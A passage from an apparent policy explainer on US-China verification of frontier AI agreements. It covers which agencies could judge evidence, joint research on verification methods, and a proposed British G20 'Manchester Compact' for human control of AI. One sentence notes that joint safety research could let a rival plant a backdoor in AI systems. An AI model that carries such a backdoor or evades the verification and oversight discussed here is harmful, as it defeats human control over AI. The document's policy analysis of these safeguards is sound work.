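Daley concedes that if a government believes a lead in AI will give it a lasting and decisive advantage, it has no reason to warn its rival, and no monitoring technology can give it an interest in restraint. This may do more damage to a deal than any of the problems above.

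### Who would do the checking

Two-party verification also requires each government to have someone who can judge the evidence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither does yet. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows the most about testing models but has no power to give orders. The National Security Agency has more power but focuses more narrowly on cyber operations. China has no clearly empowered body to assess the risks of frontier models. Generalist diplomats and security officials ran a channel between the two governments in 2024, but it did not continue after the American administration changed.

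This gap would hurt checks on declared models more than the search for hidden sites, because both countries already have agencies that analyze satellite images. Asia Society expects several limited arrangements to emerge over a year or two rather than one arms-control treaty.

Researchers have started on the technical work of verification between the United States and China. Koopmanschap and Barten cover most methods of finding chips, but not how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and European researchers published on November 24, looks at how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. The researchers discuss three complementary ways of checking these claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say these methods vary in maturity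 and need more research, testing and contact with governments and companies. The paper commits neither government to anything, but it is useful that people from both countries could agree on a list of options.

They also want both sides to be able to trust the research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is difficult because joint work can leak sensitive information or give one side a chance to plant a backdoor, but says verification methods may still be a suitable subject for cooperation. IFP wants the US government to use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together.

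### Britain's Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham is seeking a many-party agreement. In September, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global deal, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). On November 30, he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will promote a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

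Agreement will be hard to reach. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico story, says that on a very tight schedule, the plan has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies.

As announced, the compact covers how countries and companies should behave but doesn't include a search for undeclared compute. Independent safety checks could eventually provide the neutral judgment that a two-party treaty lacks, but Beijing would have reason to object if the judges came from Britain, which shares intercepts with the United States.

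The G20 would bring in some countries that a two-party treaty leaves out, including Japan and South Korea, which supply chipmaking equipment and memory. The Netherlands is represented only through the European Union, and Taiwan and Malaysia are not members, so inspectors would still need separate arrangements to see TSMC's orders or enter a Malaysian data center.
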